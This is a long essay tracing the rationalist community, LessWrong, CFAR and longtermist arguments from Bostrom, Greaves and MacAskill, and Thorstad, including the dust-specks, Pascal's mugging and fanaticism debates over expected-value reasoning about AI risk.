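The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of just four threes is already far greater than the number of atoms in the universe.

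In a comment headed *How bad is the torture option?*, one reader tried to calculate how many dust specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture. He supposed that a moment of the worst torture is 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, times as bad as a dust speck, and that people have ten perceptions a second. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (he made it 1.5 billion, a mistake that does not affect the answer), so the torture is as bad as roughly 8 quadrillion specks. That is practically nothing compared with 3^^^3, so the torture is the lesser evil if harms to different people can be added together at all.

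Hanson answered that torture was obviously the right choice. Most readers chose the specks. Yudkowsky at first withheld his own view to avoid influencing them, then in January 2008 argued for choosing torture, in a version with a googolplex of people. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup>.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to compare one person tortured for fifty years with a googol people tortured for a second less than fifty years. The second seems worse. Reducing the suffering slightly again and multiplying the victims by another googol seems worse still. After enough of these steps, the victims are a googolplex people with dust specks in their eyes. Anyone who agrees at every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences, like a driver who goes from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose.

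A reader who wants to reject the conclusion has to reject at least one step of the argument. They might think that there is a threshold, as with an iron bar that springs back undamaged from any force below 100 newtons. Pushing five billion of these bars with 90 newtons each does no damage, but pushing one with 110 newtons does. The reader would then have to accept that somewhere on the scale of pain, a barely noticeable difference matters more than any number of extra victims.

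He could instead deny that suffering in different people adds up. A reader replying to *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* argued that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes remain a trillion separate events, and that no one experiences the total. Taken strictly, this would mean that a thousand tortures are no worse than one, since they too happen to separate people. A more moderate view allows adding only when the harms are similarly serious. On that view a thousand tortures can be worse than one, but each step in Yudkowsky's series compares harms that are almost identical, so the view would allow adding there too.

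Another argument for choosing torture does not require adding up people's suffering. Most people would rather blink than have a speck in the eye, even though an extra blink presumably raises their chance of being caught and tortured by a sadist by more than one in 3^^^3. They should therefore prefer a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture to a certain speck. If all 3^^^3 people accept that chance, the expected number of victims is one. The reply is that the victim in Yudkowsky's example never entered a lottery, and that everyone else's willingness to accept a tiny risk does not justify the torture to the person who suffers it.

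Critics of utilitarianism still often cite the dust specks case. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes one of them, Émile Torres, before defending Yudkowsky's answer. A follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, puts the argument from small steps first among five. But the argument for AI safety does not depend on the case, because someone who refuses to weigh dust specks against torture can still add up the deaths that extinction would cause. That person needs to decide whether the danger is real, how much a small reduction in it is worth, and whether people not yet born count.

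People can conclude by multiplication that extinction matters more than almost anything else without learning which work would prevent it. In an interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky argued that existential risk should come before environmentalism. A commenter on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* accepted the principle but found the practice "very murky". Global warming, for example, also affects society and so has some influence on existential risk.

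### Harry Potter and the readers

Yudkowsky reached his largest new audience through fiction. Between February 2010 and March 2015 he serialized online *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. He told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said he could explain a proof of Bayes' rule with diagrams, but needed a story to show what Bayesian reasoning feels like.

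Chapters of the story directed readers to posts on LessWrong, and a quarter of the 1,636 respondents to the site's 2013 survey said they had discovered it through the story. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 that year how they had first come into contact with the organization, and four named the story.

The surveys are the best available description of LessWrong's users, although they cover only people who chose to answer. In 2016, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists, a minority even among people committed enough to complete a long questionnaire about the community. The site also had a reputation for attracting neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and equality, but only 28 respondents, fewer than 1%, identified as such.

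The 2023 LessWrong survey had 558 respondents, about four-fifths fewer than in 2016. Turnout depends partly on where the organisers advertise and how long the questionnaire is, so the drop doesn't show that the site lost the same share of its users. Three-quarters of respondents were cisgender men and 10% were women, and most were between 25 and 35. Almost half lived in the United States and 79% were non-Hispanic white. Most had a degree and worked in computing, engineering or another technical field. Two-thirds were atheists. In politics, 32% chose "liberal", 25% "libertarian" and 22% "social democratic". One would expect these traits in a pool of future AI researchers, but the surveys can't show whether the site turned such people towards AI or attracted people who were already heading there.

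### Decline, relaunch and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, peaking at more than 15,000 page views a day. Many core members then stopped posting. Some had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and could talk in person, and MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject suited LessWrong. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013, and much of the community's attention shifted to it.

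The members who stayed had to deal with abuse of the voting system. In July 2014 moderators banned a user called Eugine_Nier for downvoting other members' posts en masse, and by December he had apparently returned under another name. Two years later the moderators turned off downvoting for a time. Activity on the site was lowest in 2016 and 2017.

A group that included Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality began trying to revive the site in 2016. Oliver Habryka posted a welcome to "LessWrong 2.0" in June 2017, an open beta followed on 20 September, and the rebuilt site replaced the old one in 2018. Its organisers also introduced a yearly review in which users write assessments of old posts and vote on the best. For 2018, they had more than 2,000 posts to choose from. The review gives good work a second chance to be noticed and lets readers judge whether it has lasted, but those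 readers are users of the site rather than independent specialists.

In 2018 the team also launched the AI Alignment Forum, a curated companion site for technical discussion of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Researchers could now publish unfinished arguments to readers who already knew the problem, without waiting for a journal or explaining why the problem mattered. These readers are also likely to share a writer's assumptions, so their approval is weaker evidence of quality than approval from sceptical outsiders.

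Both sites were still running in 2026 under Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel that it began acquiring in late 2022. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX tried to recover about $5 million in grants from Lightcone, some of which had gone towards buying the campus. A group that studies Yudkowsky's Sequences announced its sixty-third meeting at Lighthaven for 30 December 2025.

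### The Center for Applied Rationality

Reading about biases does not necessarily cure them, and some rationalists wanted to teach in person. After a "minicamp" in the summer of 2011, Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) as a spin-off from the Singularity Institute. It took that name in 2012.

CFAR runs workshops that aim to change people's mental habits, using techniques drawn from probability, decision theory, psychology and behavioural economics. Its advisers have included the psychologists Paul Slovic and Keith Stanovich, who study how people misjudge risks and reason badly. Jennifer Kahn, who wrote about a workshop for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016, found that the techniques helped her change some of her habits, but she disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

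CFAR also ran a small randomised trial with 50 participants. It reported that people who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident in their ability to reach their goals, based on surveys of the participants and people close to them. Random assignment strengthens the result because it makes it less likely that the people who attended were simply more determined to improve. But the participants knew whether they had attended, and the people close to them presumably knew too, which could have affected their answers. Lower neuroticism and greater confidence also do not show that anyone formed more accurate beliefs or made better decisions.

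The evidence was therefore thin for an organisation that wanted to improve human judgement. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy nevertheless granted CFAR $304,000 over two years for a summer programme, and in July it added $1,035,000 over two years for general support.

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety by improving the thinking of people working to reduce existential risk from AI. This brought CFAR closer to Yudkowsky's original reason for teaching. It also made it harder for CFAR to stay neutral about its students' conclusions, because it now had a particular use in mind for their reasoning.

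Some members of the community doubt that the wider project worked. In *Book Review*, an essay on the book *How Minds Change*, a LessWrong member recalls the early hope of teaching humanity to reason well enough to make accurate decisions and predictions, and asks readers to excuse him for calling the community a failure. The 60 or so workshops that CFAR held between 2012 and early 2020 were never likely to achieve that goal. They could still matter to AI safety, which was then so small a field that a few dozen recruits would make a difference. CFAR began offering a revised programme in 2025, with Salamon as its president.

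## Astronomical waste and the case for longtermism

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom made the kind of moral calculation that Yudkowsky taught his readers to make in 2007 and 2008, multiplying to compare how much good different choices would do. Bostrom's result was so large that most other good causes looked trivial by comparison. Longtermists built their case on his paper, and many of them concluded that work on AI safety could do more good than fighting poverty or disease.

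### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and he estimated how many lives that energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

He assumed that the supercluster contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each one capable of 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If a computer simulation of a brain can have experiences like ours, the number of minds that could exist at one time is:

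10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

If each mind lives for a century, 10<sup>38</sup> lives are lost with a century's delay. A century has about three billion seconds, so roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives are lost with every second of delay. Bostrom also estimated the loss for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious. With ten billion people around each star, it is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

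The losses in these calculations are happy lives that never begin, not deaths. Bostrom counts them as losses, as the total view does. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on how many other happy people there are or on when it is lived. He thought his conclusion would hold even if these two assumptions were weakened somewhat, because the numbers are so large.

### Safety over speed

Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than hastening space settlement, because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. The calculation can at first seem to favor haste, since bringing settlement forward by a single second through faster economic growth would be worth 10<sup>29</sup> lives, far more good than any charity could do.

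Suppose the future lasts *T* years and each year is worth the same. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when:

d = 0.01 × T

Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Pablo (2023), in a revision of an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the subject, estimated that a decade's delay would lose perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of extinction over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

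The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. Someone who finds 10<sup>29</sup> absurd can still accept that safety matters more than speed if they think the future could be very long and that future lives count. Later writers mostly kept this part of the paper. According to the forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase usually mean the cost of humanity never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.

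In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but he became more cautious after thinking about how AI systems work. Bostrom gave utilitarians a reason for the same caution that did not depend on any views about AI.

### Parfit, Beckstead and the Future of Humanity Institute

The British philosopher Derek Parfit anticipated Bostrom's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a far greater one between the two wars.

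With today's population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills all 8 billion, or 80 million more. Most people would be right if only the number of deaths mattered, but the survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, and their descendants might live for millions of years. The second war leaves no survivors. Even David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism, opens *High risk, low reward* (2023) with this comparison. He lists losses that do not depend on counting people not yet born, such as the end of every culture and of all art and science.

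In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead defended a related conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's. He argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. This includes more than survival, since a civilisation can last for a long time and still go badly.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. It offered researchers university posts to study extinction at a time when the Singularity Institute struggled to get academics to listen. Participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophes at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, though people who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at the institute, and his colleague Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) there,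 in which he estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Bostrom also presented his argument to effective altruists in a talk called *Astronomical stakes* at their San Francisco conference in 2015.

### Strong longtermism and its numbers

Bostrom had addressed his paper mainly to utilitarians. MacAskill, who had proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves wanted an argument that more people could accept. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines the view as a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how a graduate chooses a career. The claim is that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (from about a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in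 the near future.

One objection is that the effects of most actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions persist once the world enters them. Extinction is one. Another would be rule by a superintelligence that had taken power from humans, or by a dictator who used AI police to prevent rebellion and then handed power to an AI that never aged. An action that changes the chance of entering such a condition could therefore have a lasting effect.

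Greaves and MacAskill then compare ways of spending $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The smallest, 10<sup>14</sup>, assumes ten billion people a century for a million years and no settlement of space. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate.

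For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore cut the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each lot cuts the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplied by 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that is worth 100 lives. Their results for asteroids and pandemics come from similar sums:

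| Use of $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> future people | 10<sup>14</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety work beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. A survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk was 5%, suggests that an estimate of 0.1% is cautious. Greaves and MacAskill have no comparable evidence that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe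 in a hundred.

Greaves and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to careers. Adam, an imaginary graduate, can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and they conclude that AI safety is better in expectation. A reader in Adam's position could take this as a reason to enter the field. They limit the argument to a world that neglects the far future, and are unsure whether it would still hold if 10% of the world's income already went to the best longtermist projects.

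MacAskill made a milder case to the public in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that future generations deserve much more protection, but not that they always come first. He told Publishers Weekly in *Future People Count* (2022) that he had begun by giving over 10% of his income to global health charities. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of the book, objected that resources spent on distant descendants have to come from people alive now.

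### People who might never exist

People who reject the total view often hold a *person-affecting* view, which says that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills but not for those who are never born because of it.

Bostrom considered this objection in 2003. He estimated that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would deprive the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life each. He placed this loss in the same broad range as poverty and disease. Someone with this view should think existential risk very important, but might still do more good by working on something else.

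Bostrom thought new technology might stop ageing within the lifetimes of some people then alive, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Those people could then enjoy billions of years of experience, so even a small chance might be worth an enormous amount to them. But they can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian always chooses safety.

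Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection with the example of AI. A world controlled by a hostile superintelligence or a permanent dictator might still contain vast numbers of people or conscious machines. Preventing that outcome would improve the lives of a large future population, so the case for preventing it does not depend on valuing extra people for their own sake. Their answer does not cover an AI that kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind. On a person-affecting view, that outcome is no worse than any other extinction.

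Bostrom mentions a further difficulty in a footnote. Almost any significant policy affects which couples meet and when they conceive, so the better future would contain different people from the worse one. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody in the better future is better off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill find strict views implausible because such views cannot rank a flourishing world above a miserable one with different inhabitants. A looser version, which pairs people in one future with people in the other and compares how well off they are, supports Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion about AI.

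### Cluelessness

Another objection is that nobody can tell what their actions will do over thousands of years. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised this objection to judging acts by their consequences. Even deciding where to shop may change who is born, and those people and their descendants will have far larger effects on the world than any the shopper had in mind.

Greaves had replied in 2016 that for trivial choices these unforeseeable effects are as likely to favour one option as the other, and so cancel out in expectation. Funding AI safety differs from a trivial choice because it is intended to affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

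Yet attempts to reduce a risk sometimes increase it. Looking for asteroids, the best-understood danger in the table, seems harmless, but Ord considers research into deflecting them a mistake, because the same technology would be useful to miners and armies and could more easily send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. In AI, the Singularity Institute's annual conference played a part in the founding of DeepMind, a company set up to build the kind of machine the institute feared.

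How sure does a donor have to be? Suppose a project has a probability *q* of helping and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected benefit is then:

(q − (1 − q)) × B = (2q − 1) × B

where *B* is the benefit if it succeeds. Take the lowest estimate for AI safety, 100 lives per $100. If *q* is 51%, the expected benefit is two lives, 80 times as good as bednets. If *q* is 49%, the donation costs two lives. A donor who cannot tell 49% from 51% does not know whether she is making an excellent gift or a terrible one, and using a larger estimate of the future population only raises the stakes on both sides.

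Some philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One option is then definitely better only if it comes out ahead on every probability in the range. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would make AI safety worse than bednets. They calculate that a figure as low as 0.001 lives per $100 would require assuming 10<sup>14</sup> future people, a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe, and that $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes. They admit that they are less sure of their answer to this form of the objection. Their example also describes work that is almost useless, so it does not address a donor's suspicion that the work does harm.

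They also imagine a medieval longtermist who might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because she had no idea how important science would become. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, and can allow for possibilities they have not thought of. A society that distrusts its present ideas can also fund research into better ones, or invest its money until someone finds them. These are good reasons for a longtermist to keep learning, but weaker reasons to be confident about any particular project.

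### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

Thorstad accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument, but disputes the arithmetic. Starting from a model that Ord had used, he argues that if the danger to humanity continues, a greater danger does not make reducing it more valuable, contrary to the usual assumption.

Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of one century of human life. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is:

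v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, together with the expected value of everything afterwards, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these equal *v*/*r*, so the project gains:

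fr × v/r = fv

The risk *r* cancels out because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but also shortens the future that the project saves. Removing this century's risk would be worth one extra century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

The result makes a large difference to Greaves and MacAskill's figures. In their example, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the total risk is 20% a century, the fraction of it removed, *f*, is one in 20,000. With ten billion lives in a century, *fv* is 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. AI safety still saves more lives per dollar than bednets, but by a factor of two instead of 4,000 or more.

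Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would make the value of reducing extinction risk astronomical. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Even a project that somehow reduced the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century. In each case the value would be far higher if the starting risk were low, so pessimists about extinction have the weakest grounds for thinking that preventing it is astronomically valuable.

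Longtermists can reply that the danger will not continue. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level *s*, the gain from cutting this century's risk is approximately:

f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − s)/s

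Suppose *r* is 20%, the perils last two centuries and *s* is 0.01%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If *s* is 1%, the value drops to 1.6 centuries. If the perils last fifty centuries, it drops to about a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety whatever anyone did now. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

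Everything then turns on whether the risk will fall soon and very far. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this weak:

- Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people already, so acting for humanity as a whole would multiply the number of people either country cares about by less than seven.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in 2020 in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. In his model consumption causes the danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology.
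- Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus could probably reach Mars.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disputes Thorstad's treatment of space, although he too suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without some transformative development.

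Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for AI safety. He says in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, and that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. If that is right, making a superintelligence safe would remove one danger and also help to prevent all later ones, and the astronomical estimates of its value would apply again. But Greaves and MacAskill fear that a dictator with AI police would also be a single power that nobody can remove. A longtermist who relies on this argument has to explain what would keep the controlling entity good for millions of years.

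Greaves and colleagues' *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad co-edited, reprints the case for strong longtermism alongside work by its critics. In one chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that standard population models do not make reducing extinction risk uniquely cost-effective. The book also includes chapters by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales on deceptive AI systems, so arguments that once appeared mainly on blogs and forums are now in a peer-reviewed volume from Oxford University Press.

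### Whether AI safety needs longtermism

In April 2022, a few months before MacAskill's book came out, Scott Alexander questioned why effective altruists focused on the distant future. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that readers under about fifty might die from unaligned AI, along with everyone they knew. This gives people a reason to care about the risk even if they don't accept that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do.

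With 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Saving that many people with bednets would cost $320 billion, at $4,000 a life. Alexander himself used a smaller example, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, or about $30 million given to good charities.

Whether this is enough depends on how likely the catastrophe is. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work would save 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100, which is about a third as good as bednets. But if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 0.3%, and the money still prevents 1% of catastrophes, AI safety work saves more present lives per dollar than bednets do. At the 5% that AI researchers gave in the survey, it saves 16 times as many. Someone who accepts that estimate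 can make the case for AI safety without longtermism, while someone who thinks the danger is one in a thousand probably needs to count future people.

Alexander described a choice on which the two views would differ. One project would certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, and another would have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two projects are equally good for anyone who counts only the present generation, since each is worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would strongly prefer the second. Alexander thought such choices almost never come up in practice.

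MacAskill replied in the comments that the agreement was fragile and could break down as more money went into reducing existential risk or the evidence changed. The views differ on how much to spend. Someone who counts only people alive today and uses the cost-effectiveness of bednets as her standard should stop paying once reducing the risk by one percentage point costs more than $320 billion. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the same standard would justify paying $4 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that democratic governments could not act on such a conclusion and do not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

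*More Longtermism* (Ball 2022) quotes a more gruesome example from the journalist Matthew Yglesias. Suppose climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would reduce this to 0.0001%. Yglesias says a certain kind of longtermist would have to approve of the killing. On the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, she would not, because the killing would save an expected 900 million lives and end 4 billion. On the larger estimates, the expected number of lives saved far exceeds 4 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's argument avoids the example because it considers only options that do no net harm in the near future, but the totals alone would not rule out the killing.

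The views also differ on what to fund. MacAskill worried about a future in which researchers solve alignment but somebody uses AI to lock in bad values permanently. He thought this could destroy much of the future's expected value, even if it killed nobody alive today. A campaign focused only on imminent death would give people little reason to work on preventing it.

A person who cares only about the present generation might even want to speed AI up. She could decide that the risk of misalignment is small compared with what a successful AI might do for her, including keeping her alive indefinitely. Bostrom drew attention to this conflict between present and future interests in 2003, and by 2022 MacAskill thought the accelerationist view was common in Silicon Valley.

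## GiveWell's dispute with the Singularity Institute

By June 2010, readers had asked GiveWell several times what it thought of the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, declined to recommend it, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of its arguments and management. By 2016, he was making AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, which had begun as a GiveWell project.

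Karnofsky had known people from the rationalist community since 2007 and enjoyed reading Overcoming Bias. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. A reader asked whether any charity for people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic. He would have put a lot of money into a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1%, but he had not heard of one that he expected to make a noticeable difference. He also disliked that the arguments seemed to apply equally well regardless of the facts or who was doing the work.

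### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky worried about falling for what Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it, a number far larger than the 3^^^3 of the dust specks. He is almost certainly lying. But if *p* is the probability that he is telling the truth, the expected death toll from refusing is *p* × 3^^^^3, and nobody can be confident that *p* is small enough to make that negligible. Someone who simply multiplies the probability by the number of lives has to pay. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky meant the example as a problem for expected-value reasoning, not as advice to pay the stranger.

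Karnofsky objected to acting on a probability he could not estimate at all, and he could not say that the institute's chance of success was above any particular threshold. He did not object to low probabilities themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure.

Nick Beckstead, who finished his thesis on the far future three years later, answered him in the comments. Beckstead pointed out that a single vote in some swing states has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet nobody thinks voting is a case of Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average, which is worth seven lives if seven billion people are alive. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that.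 He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since many people vote and few work on existential risk.

Beckstead also argued that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some minimum. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky complained that members of the community kept abusing this kind of reasoning by going from "I have no idea if this will happen" to "so the chance is at least one in a thousand". Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain what was wrong with that.

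### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

In August 2011 Karnofsky gave a mathematical version of his answer on GiveWell's blog. He argued that an estimate of how much good a charity does is a measurement with some error, so a donor should combine it with what she already knows about charities in general.

Suppose the true values of charities follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a variance of *V*. Someone estimates that one charity is worth *X*, and the error in the estimate is also normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of *E*. By Bayes' rule, the charity's expected value is:

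X × V / (V + E)

Let *V* be 1. An estimate of 10 with a variance of 1 becomes 10 × 1/2 = 5. An estimate of 1,000 with a variance of 1,000,000 becomes 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The second estimate starts out 100 times as large as the first but ends up about 5,000 times smaller. If the typical error is always as large as the estimate, the formula becomes X/(1 + X<sup>2</sup>), which falls as X rises above 1, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

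The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a variance of 1, a charity has less than one chance in 10<sup>23</sup> of having a true value of 10 or more, so the prior nearly rules out exceptional charities before anyone examines them. If a few charities do thousands of times as much good as the rest, a distribution with fatter tails fits better and shrinks large estimates much less. The formula also gives donors a reason to investigate further. If research left the estimate at 1,000 but cut its variance from 1,000,000 to 100, the adjusted value would rise from 0.001 to about 10.

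### Fanaticism

Philosophers now call a decision rule *fanatical* if it recommends giving up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later showed how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. In their example, a woman is certain to live for one more year. Someone offers her ten years instead with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps her chance of living at all is about two in 10<sup>22</sup>. To avoid this, she must either turn down ten times as many years at some point rather than give up a thousandth of her chance, or have circular preferences. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's small steps from torture to dust specks. The philosopher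 Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse.

One alternative is to ignore any probability below a certain threshold, but then our verdict on an action depends on how we divide it up. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each $100 cuts it by one in a trillion. Someone with a threshold of one in a billion would approve of the whole programme but reject every $100 donation to it.

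Karnofsky preferred to give rival views of the world closer to equal weight, rather than follow whichever involved the largest number. Yudkowsky objected with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average, but everyone who neglects small probabilities would buy one. Karnofsky answered that he treated well-founded probabilities differently from guesses. That answer covers the lottery, where the odds are known, but leaves open how much weight a guess should get.

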